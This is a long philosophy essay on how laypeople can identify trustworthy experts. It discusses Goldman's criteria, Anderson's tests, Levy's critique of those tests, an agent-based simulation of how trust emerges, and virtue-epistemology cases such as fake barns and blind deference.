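Goldman's formula can accommodate much of this. It gives weight to anyone who would have been less likely to agree if the claim had been false, including someone who checks a view before copying it. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much checking experts do. Worsnip agrees with Lackey that experts examine one another's work to some extent and decide whose views to pass on, so complete dependence is unlikely. Each additional expert should therefore usually count for something, though often for much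 less than the first.

Coady defends only a qualified form of going by the numbers, and uses economists' work on information cascades to show what is right in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each sees the earlier conclusions but not the evidence behind them. Suppose each expert has private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, and the first two both affirm the claim on the basis of their own evidence. Starting from even odds, the third expert puts the odds at 16 to 1 in favour before considering her own evidence. If her evidence points against the claim, the odds fall to 4 to 1, so she still affirms it. She would affirm it whatever her evidence, and so would everyone after her. A hundred endorsements would then provide no more evidence than the first two. Each of these experts is reasoning well, unlike the guru's followers, so a layperson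 who looked only for signs of blind loyalty would find none.

### Interests and biases

An expert may also gain from what he tells people. If the patient learns that the second doctor takes fees from a company that sells ibuprofen, and she knows of nothing similar about the first, she has a reason to trust the first more. Goldman regards this as common sense, and thinks such evidence is some of the easiest for a layperson to obtain. He has bias in mind as well as lying. Someone who regularly testifies for the defence in a certain kind of lawsuit depends on a reputation for doing it well, and this may distort her opinions even when she is sincere.

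He cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which compared published research on new cancer drugs by source of funding. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The difference does not prove that money swayed the researchers, because companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But readers should still take funding into account, because a company-funded study is more striking when it finds against the company's drug than when it finds for it.

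Evidence about interests has its own weaknesses. Both experts may have something to gain, and an expert with a motive to mislead may still be telling the truth. Biases that affect a whole field are harder to detect. Goldman mentions researchers who routinely overstate their evidence to attract funding, and communities that overlook relevant evidence because they exclude certain points of view. If doctors shared such a bias, the patient could find that every doctor she asked agreed with the first one, and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

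### Track records

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the layperson's best evidence. He answers the objection that only another expert could check it by arguing that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today, people who don't know astronomy can only guess whether it is true. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up.

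If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layperson can infer that the predictor has some special way of knowing, even without understanding what it is. Repairs provide the same kind of evidence. A driver may not know what is wrong with her car, but she can tell that it starts again after the mechanic replaces a part. Goldman adds that many questions have too many possible answers for guesswork to be a likely explanation of success. A doctor who names an effective medicine has picked it out from tens of thousands.

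Correct answers to yes/no questions are weaker evidence of expertise because they are easier to guess. If a thousand people guess at random, about one of them will get ten in a row right, and that is the person the public will hear about. Recoveries can also be misleading evidence, because many illnesses pass without treatment. Goldman allows for this by requiring that the treated patient, car or air conditioner recover faster than an untreated one would.

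Laypeople seldom have the records they need to judge an expert. Jurors cannot leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness's past. The patient could test the first doctor's warning by taking ibuprofen and measuring her blood pressure, but she consulted him to avoid that risk. Goldman argues that a few checks can support trust in many more people. If certain experts have proved themselves, their opinions of other experts deserve some weight, and the students they train probably have similar knowledge. The patient therefore has a reason to trust a medical council without assessing its work herself.

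### Tests that anyone can apply

Nguyen develops a related idea, the litmus test, which is a sign of success that people without expertise can recognise. To find out whether someone is an expert at throwing axes, we can hand her an axe and point to a target. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen notes that litmus tests cover more cases than Goldman's account of track records. Goldman concentrates on statements that change from esoteric to exoteric, but the axe-thrower need not state anything. A forecast of rain also fits Goldman's description poorly, since everyone understands it and only has to wait to see whether it comes true.

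Kallestrup and Cavasin apply the litmus test to their aeroplane builder, who has no credentials. They hold that even an observer who knows no engineering can aptly identify the builder as an authority once the plane flies. But they warn that this is risky for someone who knows almost nothing about the field. The builder may have assembled a kit that somebody else designed, or a dangerous plane may have survived one flight in calm weather. They still advise laypeople to look for people with credentials where institutions work properly.

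The test is more reliable when we apply it to a whole field. Nguyen cannot assess what any one aeronautical engineer tells him, but he trusts the field because planes rarely crash. He can then trust the field's licences and rankings, and therefore the individual engineers who hold them. The public can see the field's results, so trusting its credentials is more than a matter of faith.

Trust can also pass from one field to another. Most people can't tell good particle physics from bad, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who design reactors rely on the physicists. Philip Kitcher calls this kind of reasoning indirect calibration. It can also reduce trust, because an outsider has reason to doubt a theory if every field that draws on it begins to fail its own tests.

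In some fields, outsiders cannot see whether someone has succeeded. Nguyen admits that he cannot tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated nonsense. He calls such fields subtle, though he recognises that subtlety is a matter of degree. Checking an accountant's work, for instance, may take some algebra, which many adults can do but some cannot. Nguyen calls a subtle field a cognitive island if it also has no links to more testable fields. His likeliest examples are morality and the appreciation of art. An immoral person may not recognise good moral advice, and no branch of engineering depends on jazz critics' judgements, so engineering results cannot be used to test them.

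On a cognitive island, the first premise of the identification argument seems true, and a complete novice cannot reliably find an expert. The second premise is still doubtful. Nguyen points out that people with some expertise often need help from others in the same field. A person with fairly good moral judgement may be able to choose a wise adviser and learn from her. But people choose advisers using the judgement they hope to improve. In Nguyen's example, a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick a moral adviser who makes him worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and argues that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

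### Anderson's four criteria

Most public disputes about science lie between axe-throwing and morality. Climate science makes predictions, but voters cannot wait decades to see whether the long-range ones come true. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that they don't have to. As Levy (2024) reports in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, she credits citizens with a "second-order capacity" to tell reliable experts from unreliable ones. She proposes four criteria:

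- **Expertise:** whether the speaker has trained in the relevant field and is active in it.
- **Honesty:** whether the speaker has conflicts of interest or a history of misleading people.
- **Epistemic responsibility:** whether the speaker submits work to the scrutiny of other experts and answers their criticisms.
- **Consensus:** whether the experts who do well on the other criteria agree.

Anderson's list overlaps with Goldman's but has no separate place for track records. It also makes the order of inquiry clearer. Someone who starts by counting everyone with a scientific degree may find thousands of dissenters on climate change. Using Anderson's criteria, she would first identify the people who work on the climate and then ask how many of them agree.

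The consensus criterion is little help to the patient if doctors as a whole are divided about short courses of ibuprofen. Worsnip reports Michael Huemer's view that laypeople should suspend judgement in such cases, since an outsider is unlikely to answer a question that the experts could not. The patient can do this and still decide what to take. If another painkiller would relieve her knee and both doctors consider it safe, she does not need to decide which of them is right about ibuprofen.

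Anderson considers it "easy" for laypeople to identify trustworthy experts on climate change. Worsnip objects that her criteria depend largely on status. They will not persuade a voter who thinks that universities and journals favour researchers who affirm climate change, because he will think a distinguished position in the field shows only that its holder conforms. The criteria of honesty and responsibility are less vulnerable to this objection, since they concern how people behave. Even this voter can find out whether a speaker has hidden a payment from an oil company, or keeps repeating a claim without mentioning the published replies to it. It is harder for him to tell whether the speaker's reply to a criticism meets it, and Levy argues that laypeople lack the expertise to settle a dispute between experts using any of these tests.

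## Whether laypeople can use these tests

Levy has no quarrel with the tests themselves. He thinks that honesty, relevant training and the agreement of colleagues do tend to mark out reliable experts, and that people already look for such things when they choose whom to believe. But Goldman and Anderson want more from the tests. They want a layperson who has no idea which expert to trust to be able to find out by applying them, and they want the result to show that she trusts well while someone on the other side trusts badly. Levy argues that the tests cannot do this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

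1. A layperson who hears two experts disagree cannot settle their question herself, so she has to judge the experts instead.
2. When a dispute lasts, both sides can usually appear to pass the tests.
3. To find out which side really passes, she has to judge matters internal to the field, such as whether a rebuttal works or whether a source of money distorts research.
4. Judging those matters reliably takes expertise that she lacks.
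5. So in a lasting dispute, the tests cannot tell her whom to trust unless she already trusts the right people.

Goldman would accept the first premise. In a footnote, Levy allows that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than working one out, since the layperson can build on whatever the experts agree about. The argument depends mostly on the second and third premises, which Levy defends by going through the tests with climate change and COVID-19 in mind.

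### The tests in a contested case

Funding looks like the easiest thing to check, but Levy argues that a voter who seriously wonders which side it biases more cannot easily tell. If an oil company pays someone who denies climate change, a voter has a reason to discount what he says. But deniers make the same accusation against climate scientists, many of whom depend on grants for their salaries and all of whom would like to be admired. Levy himself does not believe that the two pressures are equal.

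Defenders of mainstream science often argue that a researcher who refuted the consensus would become famous. Levy replies that refuting such a broad claim would take years of work and the help of many laboratories, and a dissenter might struggle to get that help even if he were right. He also describes how the tobacco industry paid for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, partly to win friends among scientists. He says it takes expertise to see why that money corrupted research in a way that American government grants do not.

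Agreement among experts is similarly hard to assess. Goldman's point that mere followers add nothing to a consensus lets dissenters dismiss any consensus as groupthink. To judge that charge, a layperson would have to know how much scientists should rely on one another, which Levy stresses is a great deal. Co-authors usually cannot repeat each other's part of the work. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. The right amount of reliance probably differs between fields such as glaciology and computational linguistics. Someone who thinks good scientists never defer to anyone may even mistake ordinary practice for corruption.

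Anyone can look up how often other researchers cite a scientist, but a low count may mean either that the work is weak or that the field has shut the scientist out. A reviewer suggested to Levy that laypeople could recognise real experts by lines of training and citation going back generations. He agrees that this would expose cranks but doubts that it would expose more sophisticated imitators, who can recruit people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of people who spread doubt about established science. Opponents of COVID vaccines could point to Robert Malone, who styles himself the inventor of mRNA technology.

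Even track records can be hard to interpret. If a driver's new brake pads work well, she knows that her mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that she needed new ones. Whether lockdowns did more good than harm depends partly on how many deaths an economic slump causes, and Levy notes that experts still disagree about this even for the 2008 recession. Researchers have attributed to that recession at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, but other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall during recessions.

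Levy adds that when a record is clear, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. This is a good reason to expect the tests to do badly in lasting disputes, but a weaker reason to expect them to fail for any particular person. A dispute can last because many of those involved never applied the tests or did not like the result, so the tests may still help a newcomer.

A test can also help a person who can apply it only roughly. Suppose the patient gives her two doctors' opinions equal weight, so they cancel out and leave her at even odds. She then learns that the second doctor, who calls ibuprofen safe, takes fees from a company that sells it. She guesses that he would call it safe with probability 0.8 if it were safe and 0.5 if it were not. His opinion now multiplies the odds that it is safe by 1.6, while the first doctor's still multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 4.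 The odds become 2.5 to 1 that ibuprofen is unsafe, a probability of about 71%.

If the first doctor had an equally strong interest in the opposite answer, she would be back at even odds. If she could not find out whether he had one and thought the chance was 50%, she would put the probability at about 59%, so her ignorance would weaken the evidence but not eliminate it. Levy could answer that she is in no position to estimate that chance, and that in some disputes people with money have made sure she will get it wrong. This answer is stronger for tobacco research than for a disagreement between two family doctors.

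### A lay version of trespassing

Levy also compares this use of the tests to epistemic trespassing, in which an expert relies on her own assessment to decide a question in somebody else's field. Such experts are typically unreliable in that field despite their years of training, so laypeople, who lack even that training, should be less reliable still. Levy argues that choosing between the experts in a lasting dispute is itself deciding a question outside one's competence. On his view, anyone who learns that a judgement was formed this way, whether by a trespasser or a layperson, has a defeater for it, meaning a reason to withdraw her confidence in it.

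Under this definition, only experts can trespass, so laypeople cannot literally do so. (If nearly everyone is an expert in something, such as their native language, then laypeople who judge matters outside their expertise are trespassers in the full sense.) Laypeople's judgements also do less harm. A famous scientist who makes claims about another field may mislead thousands of people who respect her, but few will follow the patient's opinion of her two doctors. Levy therefore thinks laypeople have little or no duty to avoid such judgements, but he does not think this makes the judgements more reliable.

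Spotting a trespasser can take expertise. The philosopher Johnny Brennan gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that human activity is changing the climate, and asks how a novice could know that Happer is outside his field. Levy thinks the problem is worse than Brennan recognises, because climate science draws heavily on physics. A novice who knows that Happer is a physicist still does not know whether he is an outsider.

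The comparison with trespassing treats a judgement about experts as a judgement about their subject. Goldman's juror example counts against this, because a juror can ask whether a witness was drunk without reconstructing the crime. The comparison fits some tests better than others. A layperson who decides that one climate scientist has rebutted another is doing something very like trespassing, but one who checks whether a speaker has ever published on the climate is not. The trespasser has also stopped looking for anyone to defer to, while the patient who asks about fees is still trying to find the right person.

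### Extending trust

People use the tests all the time, even if the tests cannot tell them whom to trust when they start with no trust in anyone. Levy argues that people use them to extend trust they already have. The patient trusts universities and the medical council, so she trusts a doctor she has never met when she sees their names on his certificate. She extends distrust in the same way, for example when she discounts research because a company she thinks is dishonest paid for it.

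Suppose that her neighbour trusts a website about natural remedies. He finds a herbalist there, checks that she holds a diploma the website recognises, confirms that its other contributors agree with her, and makes sure that no drug company pays her. He has applied three of the tests conscientiously, yet they have led him away from anyone who knows about drugs. Telling him to check credentials would not help, because he already has. Levy thinks that people who believe climate change deniers typically go wrong in the same way, by applying the tests but starting from unreliable sources.

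That claim about how people come to hold false beliefs probably does not fit every case. Many people share articles without checking who wrote them. Levy accepts that reminders to check credentials or funding sometimes help, but only for people who already trust the right institutions. He advises people to "trust well", but admits that this may not be very useful, and would put most of the effort into making reliable sources easier to recognise.

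Some trust has better foundations than the neighbour's, and the person who has it can sometimes tell. Nguyen's trust in aeronautical engineers began with the safety of planes rather than the engineers' credentials, and such trust can extend from one field to another. A voter who has found weather forecasts mostly right has some reason to trust the atmospheric physics behind them, and climate models rely on the same physics. She is extending her trust, as Levy describes, but from something she has checked herself. Her reason is not conclusive, since a determined sceptic can accept tomorrow's forecast and still deny that it is evidence about the climate in 2100.

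### Whether this is scepticism

If laypeople have only the tests to go on, and the tests fail when they matter most, laypeople may be unable to learn anything from experts on contested questions. Doan Vu Duc, Quentin Hiernaux and Olivier Sartenaer raise roughly this objection to Levy's view. In the abstract of their reply, listed on PhilPeople, they argue that his position commits him to "radical skepticism" about whether a novice can gain knowledge from expert testimony at all. They also take him to be accusing novices who rely on general tests of a kind of fallacy, and they propose a view of the problem that is more generous to novices.

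Levy calls this a misreading in *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026). He accepts that people gain knowledge from experts and are rationally justified in holding it, but he doubts that applying the tests grounds this knowledge, as Goldman wanted it to. He thinks the tests extend trust but cannot replace it.

Levy's original paper largely supports him. In it, he wrote that people who use the tests to help choose experts can reasonably hope to gain knowledge, and that their trust is not groundless. But he also wrote that the tests cannot be used to avoid "a kind of testimonial scepticism", and he called it irresponsible for laypeople to apply them as Goldman intended. His critics could easily have taken this to mean that laypeople have no good grounds for trusting experts.

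That leads to radical scepticism, however, only if a person must be able to show that her trust is well placed before she can learn anything through it. Levy rejects that assumption. If people had to rule out groupthink and corrupt funding before relying on climate scientists, nobody outside the field could rely on them. Since people plainly do learn about the climate from scientists, he concludes that they need not rule these things out first.

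This answers the charge but has a drawback. The patient and her neighbour both checked what they could, yet on Levy's account she ends up with knowledge and he does not, because they trusted different institutions to begin with. Goldman wanted her to have a reason that she could point to and the neighbour could not, but Levy thinks there usually isn't one. This makes little practical difference to the patient, because both philosophers agree that she knows and disagree only about why.

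The question matters much more to someone who is undecided. Levy holds that the tests almost never help her, while Goldman thinks they often do. The case of the two doctors suggests that they can help a little, especially when nobody has set out to deceive her. Neither recommends that she simply believe whoever looks official. Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield have accused Levy of requiring uncritical deference to apparent experts, but Levy replies in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that they badly mischaracterise his view.

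### Displays of intellectual virtue

A layperson who cannot judge an expert's arguments might try to judge the expert's character instead. The philosopher David Matheson suggested looking for experts who take opposing views seriously and admit past mistakes. His suggestion seems sensible, because someone who does neither will be slow to correct his errors. Someone who knows no pharmacology can also notice that a doctor loses his temper whenever a patient mentions a second opinion.

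Keith Harris argues that people who follow this advice will often trust the wrong side, because non-experts are frequently better than experts at looking open-minded and independent. To an outsider, creationists look open to argument when they challenge biologists to public debates, and the biologists look dogmatic when they refuse. Promoters of conspiracy theories tell their audience to think for themselves, while scientists tell the public to trust the science.

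Harris calls some of this behaviour intellectual virtue signalling, Levy's term for trying to appear intellectually virtuous whether or not one is. The typical case is a social media commentator who offers a long, unorthodox opinion about a war one week and a pandemic the next. Agreeing with the experts attracts little attention, so the commentator has an incentive to disagree with them.

Such displays may not even be good evidence that a person has the trait. Harris cites Swami and colleagues, who found that more open-minded people were less likely to believe conspiracy theories. He also cites Altay and colleagues, whose work indicates that believers treat other people's judgements as evidence much as everyone else does, however often they are told to think for themselves. Harris describes this evidence as far from conclusive. It also concerns people who believe conspiracy theories, whereas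 he is more suspicious of those who promote them, often for profit.

The biologist might make things worse by accepting the challenge. Harris gives the example of a debate about whether the Earth is flat. The scientific arguments that it is round are few and well known, so the flat-Earther can prepare a plausible answer to each. The scientist cannot prepare in the same way, because the number of bad arguments she might face is unlimited.

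Harris also does not think that experts could solve the problem by pretending to be more virtuous, for example by publishing raw data and inviting people to interpret it for themselves. The public might then trust them more but would learn less from them. If experts really behaved as the public seems to want, their work would suffer. A scientist who insisted on repeating other people's research before relying on it would struggle to find funding and would make little progress on her own questions. Doctors who carefully considered every proposed treatment for COVID-19 would have wasted much of their time, and a few would have reasoned their way to a wrong conclusion.

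One could object that this is a caricature of intellectual virtue. An open-minded person need not take the flat Earth seriously, and an independent thinker can rely on others if she chooses them well. Harris is willing to grant this, but points out that laypeople respond to what looks like virtue to them, and few have such a refined idea of virtue.

Harris's examples come mostly from people with an audience to win, and he does not measure how often displays of virtue mislead people elsewhere. A family doctor talking to a patient in private is in a different position. If he tells her that he got her last prescription wrong, he gives her a reason to complain about him, which a doctor who only wanted to look humble would probably avoid. A podcaster who announces that he questions everything takes no such risk. Laypeople would do better to give weight to behaviour that is risky to fake. Harris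 hopes that they can learn to see through the safer displays, as most of us have learned not to judge a used car salesman by his friendly manner.

### Learning whom to trust from results

People learned to be wary of friendly car salesmen partly because the cars they sold broke down. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2025) use a computer simulation to investigate whether a community could learn whom to trust from experience alone, before anyone in it is labelled an expert.

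Their model adapts one that Jeffrey Barrett, Brian Skyrms and Aydin Mohseni published in 2019. In the original, each simulated person, or agent, has an urn of balls marked with the names of all the agents, plus a ball for nature. The agent draws a ball at random and either consults the agent named on it or observes nature directly. If it gets a true belief, it adds another ball like the one it drew, which makes it more likely to do the same again. Poor observers gradually come to rely on better ones.

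Barrett and his colleagues stipulated how reliable each agent was, whereas Douven and Kriegeskorte use real people's answers. Their data come from a study by Stinson and colleagues, in which 376 Americans estimated the probability that each of 1,200 general knowledge claims was true, such as the claim that the first handheld calculator was built before 1975. The claims covered six areas, including history, science and sport, and half of them were true. Each agent in the simulation copies one participant's answers. The agents cannot observe nature, so they can rely only on their own fixed answers and on one another.

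At the start, every urn contains 376 balls, one for each agent, including its owner. In each round, every agent goes through the same steps:

1. It picks one of the 1,200 claims at random.
2. It draws a ball and looks up the probability that the agent named on it, the informant, gave to that claim.
3. It learns whether the claim is true and calculates a Brier score for both answers. This is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so a lower score is better.
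4. If the informant's score is lower than its own, it adds a ball with the informant's name. Otherwise it adds a ball with its own name.

Suppose the claim is true, the agent gave it a probability of 0.6, and the informant gave it 0.9. The agent scores 0.4², or 0.16, and the informant scores 0.1², or 0.01. The agent therefore adds a second ball with the informant's name to the urn, which raises the chance of consulting this informant again from 1 in 376 to 2 in 377. One round has little effect, but the simulation runs for up to 1,000 rounds.

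The agents never calculate how reliable anybody is. Douven and Kriegeskorte compare the process to forming a habit, and say that it involves no evaluation of track records. But the extra balls in effect tally the occasions on which an informant did better, so the urn contains a crude track record, even though the agents don't consult it as one.

In the first version of the model, each agent draws only from its own urn. In a typical run described by Douven and Kriegeskorte, the better agents steadily attracted more consultations. After 1,000 rounds, how often others consulted an agent had a correlation of about 0.81 with how many of the 1,200 claims it had judged correctly, and about −0.53 with its average Brier score, where lower is better. Consultations of the five worst agents also increased, but far more slowly than those of the five best.

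In the second version, the agents share reputations. Before each round, the simulation pools the contents of all the urns, and every agent draws from the pool but still adds its new ball to its own urn. An agent can then consult somebody new because others have had good results with them. Douven and Kriegeskorte ran each version 1,000 times and found that pooling led the community to its best members faster and more accurately. They measure the improvement with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical variation within each group. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large, and most of theirs were far higher. The correlations themselves differed much less, and the values of d are so high partly because repeated runs of the same simulation vary so little.

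The agents also scored better than they would have by relying only on themselves, but the scoring method makes this result less impressive. Once the truth is known, the published algorithm scores each agent on the better of the two answers for that round, so consulting someone can never lower the score. A patient, by contrast, has to decide whether to believe her doctor before she knows who is right.

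This advantage shrinks over the rounds. Douven and Kriegeskorte explain that an agent sometimes rewards a poor informant for a lucky answer and then keeps going back. They suggest adding a second urn to count each informant's failures, so that the agent could discard an informant's balls after, say, three failures. The rule for ties probably contributes too. An agent that draws its own name always ties with itself and so adds another ball with its own name, which, with a private urn, makes it more likely to draw its own name again. If an agent did at least as well as its informants half the time, it would be drawing its own name in nearly half of all rounds by the end.

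### When the answer comes late or never

Everything the agents learn depends on the third step, in which they always find out, immediately and without error, whether the claim is true. They also have up to 1,000 chances to learn, while a patient may ask only a few serious questions about drugs in her life. Pooling results with other patients would help her, but only once somebody has discovered the right answers.

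The agents also learn how reliable an informant is in general rather than on each subject. Each agent has one urn for all six areas, so an informant who does well on sport becomes more likely to get questions about science. Kallestrup and Cavasin tie authority to a subject, and a person who learned to defer as these agents do would often defer to authorities on subjects outside their competence. A separate urn for each subject would be an obvious remedy, but the agents would then have fewer results to learn from in each.

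Douven and Kriegeskorte present the model as a description of how trust can arise, and leave open when such trust is justified. They also see it as complementing Goldman's account, since a layperson may still want to examine the records of people already regarded as experts. Their results support his optimism about fields where outcomes are quick and visible. For example, a town could find its best mechanics this way without anyone knowing how an engine works.

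Nobody can yet check a forecast of the climate in 2100 against the outcome. Other outcomes can't be observed even after the event. When a country has locked down, nobody can observe how many of its people would have died without the lockdown, so laypeople have to rely on experts' estimates, and the experts disagree. Levy's objection applies here too, because people who learn the outcome from others must first decide whom to trust about it.

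The same rule can lead a community to trust the wrong people. Suppose everyone in Croce's closed community takes the healer's word for whether a treatment has worked. The members would reward anyone who agreed with him. Emma, who has read a medical textbook, would lose standing whenever she was right and he was wrong, and pooling reputations would only spread these mistaken judgments faster.

Even accurate feedback can mislead if it is about the wrong thing. If the patient ignores her doctor and takes the ibuprofen her neighbour recommends, her knee will probably feel better that evening. Her blood pressure may rise, but she is unlikely to feel it. Going by what she can feel, she would become more likely to follow her neighbour's advice again.

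## Normal conditions and misleading surroundings

Asking a doctor rather than a neighbour about a drug is a good policy only where people with medical licences usually know about drugs. Conditions for deferring are normal when a community divides intellectual work sensibly and its institutions pick out the people who know each subject, so that most recognised experts are epistemic authorities. Kallestrup and Cavasin call this the good case.

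In the bad case, most recognised experts are not authorities, but a layperson could not detect this, so she has no reason to stop relying on them. A competent person would stop relying on the town's medical certificates if everyone knew that most of them were forged.

### Barney and Audrey

The bad case is modelled on Goldman's 1976 story of the fake barns. In Kallestrup and Cavasin's version, Barney replaces Lackey's Fiona and looks from the road at a real barn among painted fronts. If he had looked up a minute earlier, he would have formed a false belief in the same way.

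Sosa thinks that Barney, unlike the walker who took a disguised dog for a sheep, is right because he recognises a barn when he sees one. For Sosa, only local conditions matter for eyesight. The light is good and nothing blocks Barney's view of the barn, so the fake fronts along the road make no difference. Barney is lucky to be in a position to use his eyesight well, but he does use it well, and his belief is apt.

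Kallestrup and Cavasin's Audrey is an ordinary layperson in the bad case. She looks for someone with the right professional role, happens to find one of the few recognised experts who know the subject, and believes the true answer he gives her. Any of the recognised experts who don't know the subject would have looked just as good to her. Suppose, for example, that impostors with convincing certificates run nine of the ten medical practices in her town, and that she registers with the tenth.

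Kallestrup and Cavasin hold that her deferral is apt. She has the same skill as anyone in the good case, and she succeeds by using it in a situation that happens to be favourable.

The comparison with barns is less exact than it looks, because a certificate's value as evidence depends on how it was issued. Suppose the tenth doctor passed a demanding examination and the other nine forged their papers. He has his certificate because of what he knows, so Audrey relies indirectly on his knowledge when she trusts it. Now suppose instead that the medical council sells certificates to anyone who pays, and that the tenth doctor, who happens to have learned medicine abroad, bought his too. His certificate then has nothing to do with his knowledge, so Audrey's luck is closer to the walker's, and it is hard to see why her deferral should count as apt. Kallestrup and Cavasin's description covers both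 versions, but it may fit the corrupt council better, since they use "expert" for people with official standing and say that most experts in the bad case lack authority.

### Fully apt but not secure

A deferral is fully apt, or reflective, if the deferrer is also rightly aware that it is apt. On Sosa's earlier view, Audrey's deferral would not have qualified. He required a second competence, the ability to tell when circumstances are suitable for relying on one's ordinary skill, and someone who cannot tell real experts from false ones seems to lack it. In his 2021 book he relaxed this requirement, allowing people to assume that background conditions are in order unless they have reason to doubt it. Barney may assume that what looks like a barn is a barn, and Kallestrup and Cavasin infer that Audrey may assume that someone with all the usual marks of an authority is one. Her deferral is therefore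 fully apt as well.

The change makes sense, because the patient in the good case, who has never met a skilled impostor, could not spot one either. If that inability ruled out reflective deferral, hardly anyone could defer reflectively. But a default assumption is easy to lose. If Audrey read that inspectors had closed six practices in her town, she could no longer take her own doctor's standing for granted, even though he would be just as good a doctor.

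On this account, Audrey's deferral is not secure. A deferral is secure only if the deferrer could not easily have lost her competence while still being able to judge whom to ask. Audrey's skill and shape would have been the same at any of the ten practices, but her situation would have been wrong at nine of them. Sosa ranks secure knowledge above reflective knowledge because it depends less on luck.

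Normal conditions do not guarantee security. Kallestrup and Cavasin derive that guarantee only by assuming, for part of their argument, that the recognised experts and the authorities are the same people. In a town with ninety-nine good doctors and one impostor, a patient who very nearly registered with the impostor is insecure too.

### Whether Audrey knows

Philosophers who deny that Fiona and Barney know they are looking at a barn would presumably also deny that Audrey has knowledge. Kallestrup and Cavasin point to experimental studies in which ordinary people tend to say that someone in Barney's position does know. These studies give Sosa some support, but people may be more willing to attribute knowledge based on eyesight than knowledge based on trust in strangers.

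We can test the verdict by making the luck more visible. Suppose ten equally skilled patients each choose a different practice and ask whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Nine of them ask impostors, who say yes, and the patients believe them. Only Audrey is told that she should not. Because all ten reasoned alike, Audrey may seem to have merely been lucky.

But Audrey's belief is connected to the facts in a way that a correct prediction of a lottery win is not. She believes the warning because her doctor gave it, and he gave it because of what he knows about ibuprofen. If new research showed the combination to be safe, he would probably change his advice, and she would change her mind. The other nine patients have no such connection to the facts. So she does seem to know, at least in Sosa's basic sense. But she has no assurance that the same method would work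 at another practice, which is a good reason not to recommend it to a friend.

This defence works if the impostors forged their papers. If the council sells certificates, Audrey still gets her answer from someone who knows, but her skill does not explain how she found him. She may know about ibuprofen only as Lackey's Morris knows where the Sears Tower is, by having asked someone who could tell him.

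### Good reasons and real authority

Audrey would have had equally good reasons to believe an impostor. In *Fake Authority Country* (2025), Jamie Watson considers whether such reasons are enough to give someone expert authority. They are enough on what he calls standpoint-dependent accounts, which hold that a layperson should treat someone as authoritative if she has good reasons to believe that person is an expert, and that expert authority is nothing more than this. But some experts act irresponsibly in ways that laypeople cannot detect. Watson argues that responsible experts who disagree with them still have an authority that does not depend on what laypeople can see. He calls this the standpoint-independent dimension of authority, and holds that it involves more than superior knowledge.

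Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, defends a similar position against Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik, who argue that experts on matters of public interest need the public's trust to have authority. Watson's counterexample is Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth who was right although nobody believed her. He also imagines laypeople who read old books by supporters of the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air, and find these writers humbler and more honest than the supporters of germ theory. Those impressions would not make the miasma theorists the right people to believe about infection.

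Kallestrup and Cavasin also treat authority as a matter of fact, so the impostors in Audrey's town have none. Her reasons matter to whether she is to blame for believing one of them. Watson accepts that Cassandra's contemporaries were not necessarily at fault, and the same goes for a patient fooled by a flawless forgery.

Watson also thinks experts can lose their authority by misusing their competence, for example to deceive people. Kallestrup and Cavasin's definition of an authority mentions only evidence and skill, so a well-informed liar still meets it. Deferring to him fails because his answer does not come from his competence. Suppose every doctor in a country knew all about ibuprofen and lied about it for money. Most recognised experts there would be epistemic authorities by this definition, yet a patient would be no better off than Audrey's neighbours. For conditions to be normal,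 most recognised experts must also say what their evidence supports, which Kallestrup and Cavasin's description of the good case leaves out.

### Blind trust in a reliable community

In *The Social Virtue of Blind Deference*, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij describes the reverse of Audrey's predicament. Larry believes everything he hears, but the people around him are reliable on whatever he consults them about, and they would still have been reliable had things gone slightly differently. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that Larry gains knowledge from them and that his blind trust is an epistemic virtue where he lives.

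The argument begins with a more careful Larry, who loves the truth for its own sake and checks his informants for signs that they are untrustworthy. Hardly anyone would deny that this Larry knows what they tell him. Ahlstrom-Vij then removes his good qualities one by one:

1. **Love of truth.** Larry now checks people only because he would hate to look a fool. He still knows, just as people know what they see without any special love of truth.
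2. **Checking.** People who don't check their sources usually pick up false beliefs, but Larry's informants are reliable, so he does not.
3. **Reasons to trust.** Having evidence that a source is reliable is valuable because it leads to true beliefs, and Larry gets those anyway.
4. **Credit.** Philosophers require credit in order to rule out lucky success. The steady reliability of Larry's community already rules it out.
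5. **Sensitivity to warning signs.** This also protects people from being right by luck, and Larry has no warning signs to miss.

Many virtue epistemologists want to explain all knowledge by epistemic virtues. If the Larry who is left still knows things, they must find a virtue in him, but almost nothing in his psychology could explain his success. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that some virtues are social, meaning people have them largely because of where they are.

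Sosa's examples suggest that he would resist. He imagines an archer shooting metal-tipped arrows at a magnet so powerful that any shot near it hits the bull's-eye, and says that she deserves minimal credit at most. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that Sosa can deny her a competence only by assuming that competence must come mainly from within the person. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that Larry achieves little, and compares him to someone in a wheelchair who holds the ball while other people push him into the end zone.

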